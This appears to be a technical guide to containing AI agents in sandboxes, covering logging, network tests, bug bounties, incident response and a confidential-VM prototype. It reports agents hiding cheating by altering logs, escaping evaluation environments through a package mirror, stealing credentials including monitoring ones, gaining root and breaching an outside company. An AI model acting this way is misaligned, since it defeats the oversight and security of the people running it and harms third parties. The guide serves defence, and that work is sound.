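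The guest should have no route to the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not notice cheating. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The recorder should send entries to another machine under an account that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the proxy could then forge new entries and watch current traffic, but could not read the entries already stored.

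The capture store needs its own access log, and Okta's experience suggests a way to test it. An administrator downloads one harmless file by every available route, including the web page, the command line and a backup, and checks that each download appears in the log and triggers the expected alert. A canary token in the store adds another warning, because any use of it means someone has read the captures.

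The proxy's own secrets need separate protection. They include the real credentials, the private key of its certificate authority and any saved session keys. None of them should end up in the capture store, its backups or the proxy's crash reports.

### What investigators lose

These restrictions also limit later investigations. Anthropic discovered one model's January attack seven months later only because it still had the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues needed the agents' written reasoning to judge their motive for attacking Hugging Face. A company that studies how models behave has a good reason to keep full sessions for a long time and should protect them as carefully as its production databases.

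An operator who only wants library upgrades needs to record much less. A connection log alone would have shown the unintended internet access behind the January incident, though not why the model acted as it did.

Tracekit Box, Ghosh's sandbox, keeps signed decision records instead of a full capture. Before a command starts from the host or a connection opens, a separate program that the guest cannot reach decides whether to allow it and signs a record of the decision. Each record is linked to the previous one by a hash, so a later change to any record breaks the chain. When the job ends, the operator can export the records as one file that anyone can check offline.

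In Ghosh's demonstration, the file held 102 records, covering seven commands, 39 connections and one use of a GitHub token. It did not contain the token's value. Such a file can show which hosts the agent contacted, what the proxy refused and which key was used, without recording the key itself. It can still contain sensitive data, because it includes the text of commands, where a password that the operator has not registered as a secret could appear.

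The records cannot show everything an allowed host received. If an agent uploaded files through its model provider, as in the Claude Cowork case, an investigator could see the path and size of the request but not which files it contained. Programs the agent starts inside the guest also leave no record unless they use the network or change files that go back to the host.

The signature shows only that nobody altered the records after signing. The job may still have been harmful, or the original entries false. For example, one of the fixed bugs could have sent a real key to another site while the record named only the approved host. In all the files Ghosh reports on, the signer ran under the same user account as the sandbox software, so another program under that account could have forged entries. Customers who want stronger proof can ask for a signer under its own account and a witness on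 another machine that countersigns the records. The sandbox stops a job if it cannot save an important record. This is the right choice for preserving evidence, but it means a fault in the signer can halt every agent.

The company with 200 sessions a day can combine signed decisions with short-term storage of full bodies. If a metadata entry takes 500 bytes and an average request with its response takes 200 kilobytes, a year of metadata takes about 15 gigabytes, slightly less than one day of full bodies. The retention periods below are starting points, and the law or a contract may require others.

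| Record | Contents | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Signed decisions | Commands, destinations, refusals and the names of keys used | One year |
| Request metadata | Method, path without parameters, status and size | 90 days |
| Full bodies | Recorded before injection, redacted and encrypted | 24 hours, or until an investigation ends |
| Packets | The guest's side of the connection only, to find a network fault | Until someone fixes the fault |

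When a session triggers an alarm, the system should automatically stop deleting that session's message bodies, because 24 hours can pass before anyone looks at the alarm. An investigator should need a decryption key from a second person to read the bodies, and that person should record the reason for the request.

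## Testing the boundary and limiting the damage when it fails

A single web request from inside the guest would have revealed the open internet connection in Irregular's exercises or the empty allowlist in Claude Code. The developer with the example agent should therefore run acceptance tests, which check whether a system is ready for use, before the library upgrade starts. Writing down the expected results first helps, because an unexpected result is easy to explain away when the job is waiting.

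### Acceptance tests for the example agent

The developer runs the tests with root access in a guest built exactly like the agent's, because the agent will have root access. Several tests also need a small server and a domain that the developer controls, so that the developer can see what arrives from the guest.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Install a package, call the model and push to the agent's branch | All three work |
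| Request a page from the developer's server, another GitHub repository and PyPI's upload host | The proxy refuses all three and logs the refusals |
| Remove the proxy settings and connect to the developer's server by its address, over TCP and UDP, with IPv4 and IPv6 | Nothing arrives at the server |
| Look up a new name under the developer's domain | No lookup reaches the domain's name server |
| Contact the cloud metadata address, the host's own services and the office router | No connection opens |
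| Stop the proxy halfway through a download | The download breaks off, and every new request fails until the proxy returns |
| Call the model with a key from a second account | The call appears on the operator's account, or the proxy refuses it |
| Search the guest's disk and memory for the real keys | Only placeholders turn up |
| Send a request with a unique marker in it, then search for the marker from a second guest and try to open the capture store | The marker does not turn up, and the store is out of reach |

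The first test is needed because a guest with a broken network would pass most of the other tests. It also gives the developer a log entry to compare with the refusals.

To test whether traffic can bypass the proxy, the developer should check whether it arrives at the server. When a connection times out in the guest, the packets may still have left the sandbox and only the reply may have been lost. An agent can send data out without receiving a reply. Name lookups can also carry data out, even if the guest never receives an answer.

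A developer who copies a real key into the guest to search for it exposes that key to the guest. It is safer to pause the guest and search a copy of its disk and memory from the host. Alternatively, the developer can register a temporary key for the test and revoke it afterwards. The search should cover common encodings of the key as well as the plain text.

A proxy can also fail while it is still running. It may run out of memory, lose contact with the service that holds its policy, or receive a policy it cannot read. In each case, the guest should lose its connection. The developer should test at least the case of an unreadable policy, since a typo can cause it.

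None of these tests covers the hypervisor. The developer can check that nested virtualization is off and that the running kernel and virtual machine monitor include the latest fixes, but cannot test for a flaw that nobody has reported.

### When to repeat the tests

A script can run most of the tests in a minute or two, so the developer can run it before every unattended job and block the job if a test fails. The developer should run slower tests, such as the memory search, after any change to the policy, the proxy, the sandbox product or the host. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Someone who tests only after firewall changes would miss such a gap. For jobs that last days, a separate test guest under the same policy can repeat the network tests hourly.

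Passing a boundary test shows only that the requests the developer tried did not get through. OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror refused three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but an agent got out through it 35 hours later. A test that repeated those three requests every hour would have passed every time up to the escape, and probably after it.

The tests also cannot detect misuse of a service that the policy allows. A sandbox could pass all nine and still let the agent push private data to its own branch on GitHub. Protection against that has to come from the network graph and the limits on the agent's keys.

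### Paying outsiders to break the sandbox

Outsiders tend to try attacks that a sandbox's builders have not thought of. Vercel (2026) opened a public bounty programme for its sandbox on 18 August 2026, with up to $1 million for researchers who could break the boundary. It was due to close on 1 September, or earlier if the money ran out.

The programme let researchers try to get from the Firecracker microVM to the host, reach another customer's sandbox, or crash one. They could also attack the firewall by contacting destinations the operator had not authorised, sending data out, or retrieving keys the firewall was supposed to withhold. Escapes from the container inside the microVM did not count, because Vercel treats that container as a convenience for developers and assumes hostile code already controls the guest kernel.

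Vercel paid at least $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, at least $10,000 for a high-severity one, and between $25,000 and $50,000 for a critical one. The top reward was for reading or changing another customer's data. Vercel paid only for live demonstrations and ruled out reports based on reading code alone. This saves time on theoretical findings, though it may put off researchers who have found a real weakness but cannot turn it into a working attack. Google offers five times Vercel's top reward for a full KVM escape, so some people with the most valuable flaws may not have taken part.

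PwnEscape, the leak of host memory, is the most serious published result of this programme. Firerun cites a report that the finder received $50,000. Vercel had prepared for the challenge, but its own staff had not found the flaw. Its chief technology officer had tested the sandbox with an open-weight model without safeguards. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments and wrote a program to generate malformed input, but it did not escape.

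The programme did not remove every flaw from the sandbox. On 12 October, six weeks after the programme closed, AIR published the certificate flaw that let data past Vercel's firewall, as Smalley reported the next day. Such leaks had been within the programme's scope. A bounty therefore gives an operator flaws to fix, but a lack of further reports is weak evidence that none remain.

Few operators can offer a $1 million bounty, but a small team can have a model try to escape the sandbox. The test should run on a spare machine with no real keys and no route to other systems, since the model might get out. When choosing a hosted sandbox, the team can ask the vendor whether its bounty covers the network as well as the virtual machine, and how quickly it has fixed the flaws researchers found.

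### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on three occasions while its agents were attacking systems from their test environment. OpenAI did not stop the evaluation on the first occasion, and it resumed evaluations two days after the second.

| Alert | What set it off | What responders found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer | Agents in the ExploitGym evaluation were using the package mirror as a message board and as a way into the network | The evaluation did not have to stop |
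| 5 July | Activity on the mirror, which had failed the night before | Someone had taken over the mirror at administrator level, with a lasting user account and plugins that could run commands | Take the mirror offline, preserve its storage, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild |
| 19 July | Unusual requests to the identity system, linked to the mirror's roles | The requests came from ExploitGym runs | Stop the runs and disable the evaluation |

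OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June. The type of evaluation probably played a part, because ExploitGym's agents are supposed to attack things and a port sweep looks like part of the exercise. But the responders had also found the agents using the mirror to move through the network, which was outside the exercise. This kind of evaluation needs alerts for actions outside the exercise, such as any write to a shared service, because general attack alerts will go off all the time.

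According to Axios, a month before the first alert, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, it would have lost one evaluation. The agents had become administrators of the mirror on the evening of 26 June but did not run their own code on it until 29 June, so stopping then would have prevented that. Axios reports that by August OpenAI had paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its Astra model.

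The alert of 5 July led to a much stronger response, but the responders treated the takeover mainly as a software problem. They fixed the flaw they knew about, reported it to JFrog and let the evaluations resume on 7 July with the same unsolved tasks that had led agents to the mirror. It had also taken an outage, eight days after the takeover began, to draw attention to it. Agents that used the mirror more sparingly might have kept control of it longer.

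OpenAI reports no alert between 5 and 19 July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

### From alert to shutdown on 19 July

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents used the time well:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
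|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the mirror |
| 17:00 | Agents take control of a test endpoint that other agents connect to |
| 17:34 | An agent solves a challenge in the intended way |
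| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

OpenAI has since set time limits for alerts from the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. Under these limits, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03 on 19 July, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

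OpenAI says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that comparison after studying the incident, and an attack is easier to recognise when one already knows about it. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

The example agent is easier to monitor because a library upgrade gives it no reason to scan ports, contact the metadata service or touch a canary token. The developer can have the system pause the guest automatically if it does any of these. Repeated attempts to reach a refused destination should also trigger a pause, though a single refusal is usually caused by a package looking for a missing file. If the agent runs one job every night and one job in a hundred sets off a false alarm, the developer loses about four nights of the agent's work a year.

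### The clean-up of 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards on the mirror, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Beyond this visible damage, they also had to deal with stolen keys, files on an outside service, and machines that might contain further changes.

Other operators can use the clean-up as a model. Several of these steps can run in parallel if there are enough people, but with only one responder the order matters:

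1. **Stop the runs.** OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the evaluation from starting again. The second part is easy to forget when a scheduler restarts failed jobs automatically. The developer should pause the example agent's guest, because deleting it would destroy the contents of its memory.
2. **Cut egress.** OpenAI imposed the network restrictions described earlier. The developer should block all outgoing traffic from the guest and close any connections that are already open. Cutting egress also stops programs the agent has left running elsewhere on the network.
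3. **Revoke keys and accounts.** This includes every key the agent could have read or used, whether or not there is evidence that it did. On 19 July that meant 956 secrets in one store alone. The responder should work from a machine the agent could not reach, since an intruder on the host could read the new keys as well.
4. **Preserve evidence.** The responder copies disks, memory and logs to a separate machine before anyone cleans them. Disabling a repository, as OpenAI did, keeps its contents for investigators, while deleting it does not.
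5. **Rebuild.** OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage.

The same day, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face through stolen credentials in the files that responders had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. If OpenAI had emptied the account without saving the files, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

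It is hard to be sure that everything has stopped. By 23 July, staff had locked the weights of the family of research models and reported that every workload using them was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic. A company with many guests needs an inventory that it can check against what is running, including guests with little traffic.

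For the example agent, the full procedure might take an evening. The developer revokes the GitHub and model keys, compares the agent's branch with the last reviewed commit and starts again from a clean guest. If anything suggests that the agent reached the host, the developer should change personal passwords from another device and reinstall the host's operating system. They should also warn anyone whose systems the agent contacted, because they may have no other way of knowing.

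### Why two controls can fail together

After the incident, OpenAI recommended using several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. The benefit of a second control depends on how independent it actually is of the first.

Suppose a capable agent gets past the virtual machine in 5% of its attempts and past the proxy in 5%. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 0.25% of attempts (5% of 5%). Now suppose that 2 of each control's 5 percentage points come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. Both controls then fail in 2% of attempts because of the shared cause, and in about another 0.09% (3% of 3%) because each fails for its own reasons. The total is about 2.1%, more than eight times the rate for independent failures.

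| Controls | Chance that all fail | Failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 0.25% | 25 |
| Two, with a shared cause of 2 points | 2.09% | 209 |
| Three, all with the same shared cause | 2.00% | 200 |
| Two with the shared cause, and a third that is independent of both | 0.10% | 10 |

The percentages are invented because nobody has reliable failure rates for sandboxes, but the pattern holds for other small numbers. Adding a third control with the same weakness would prevent only nine of the 209 failures. If each control failed half as often for its own reasons, the total failure rate would fall only from 2.09% to 2.02%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it to 1.09%.

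A proxy on the same host as the guest can fail from the same cause as the virtual machine, because an agent that escapes and takes full control of the host also controls the proxy. In the example, the 2 percentage points would be the chance of such an escape. The other 3 points for the virtual machine would be the chance of lesser failures, such as a host crash. Moving the proxy to a second machine removes most of the shared cause, and the chance that both fail falls towards 0.25%.

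Putting controls on two separate machines reduces the risk less if the machines have other things in common. They may accept the same administrator password, take their settings from the same server or run the same unpatched kernel. At OpenAI, one secrets service held both keys to the mirror and credentials for the monitoring tool. A team can look for such links by asking, for each password and each management system, which controls would fail if an agent had it.

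The example developer has only one computer, so the proxy and the guest have to share it. The developer can still use limits that other companies enforce on their own machines. For example, GitHub can restrict the agent's key to one repository, and the model provider can cap spending. An agent that takes over the computer cannot change those limits with the agent's keys, but it may be able to if the developer is also logged in to GitHub as the account owner. The developer should therefore log out before an unattended run. Protecting account changes with a hardware key that someone has to touch is better still.

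### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from November 2026 that separates the proxy from the host without a second computer. The prototype puts the agent in one virtual machine and its controls in another, and the processor protects both from the host. The researchers work at Imperial College London and Microsoft.

The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read all of the machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and a small layer of firmware hide the memory from the host's kernel and hypervisor. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology. Its control machine, the Airlock VM, holds the network policy, the file policy and the real keys. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has only two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the Airlock VM runs both.

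When the example agent pushes its work, the request goes through memory that only the two virtual machines share. The Airlock VM checks the request against the policy, replaces the placeholder with the real key and opens the connection to GitHub. A request to read a file takes a similar path. The host still provides memory and processor time but does not handle the contents of the requests. This removes much of the host code that an agent in an ordinary guest could attack.

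Abdollahi and colleagues treat everything else as untrusted. The agent may control its own kernel, and the host may be hostile and collude with the agent. Even then, the network policy should hold and the agent should not be able to reach the keys. If the agent bypasses the Airlock VM and reaches the network, it still does not have the keys.

These guarantees hold only if the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM work correctly. The Airlock VM includes a complete Linux kernel, the policy software and the programs behind the two devices. Both virtual machines run the same version of Linux, so a single kernel flaw could cause both to fail, although the agent would have to reach the flaw in the Airlock VM through one of the two devices.

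Airlock also does not cover the misuse of services that the policy allows. It would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through the package mirror, because the mirror was an approved destination. It does not cover physical attacks or a host that refuses to run the virtual machines either. Some hidden channels between the agent and a hostile host remain, such as the timing of certain operations.

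The Airlock VM records each new connection and sends the records to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has confirmed its record. If an agent later took over the Airlock VM, it could add false records but not alter earlier ones. It might be able to suppress records of the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted requests. The log keeps one summary of reads and writes per open file, so investigators would not see every operation.

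The researchers measured the overhead by running 12 agent tasks six times each in every configuration. The baseline was Nvidia's OpenShell with all its parts in one confidential virtual machine.

| Measure | Baseline | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 7% longer |
| Average time per task with the ledger | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds | 11% longer |
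| Local work only, without model calls and remote tools | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 33% longer |

The overall delay is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, but local work slows down much more. The connection between the two virtual machines carries 51–70% less data per second than a connection inside one, though short messages arrive slightly faster. Most file operations lose at most 14% of their speed, but small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues take 2.5 times as long. Turning on the ledger delays each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second.

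Results varied a lot around the averages. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster under Airlock, but more because the model took fewer steps than because of the design. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agents' answers were correct, so the figures measure only speed.

No processor that fully supports Arm's technology was on sale, so they tested the functions in an emulator and measured the speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. They expect less slowdown on real hardware, which is plausible because the board handles signals from devices indirectly, but someone still has to measure it. Adapting the design to AMD's and Intel's processors would require help from both companies.

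For now, an operator can get much of the same separation by putting the proxy, keys and logs on a second computer. The host could still read everything in the guest, but an agent that took over the host would then have to get past the network policy.
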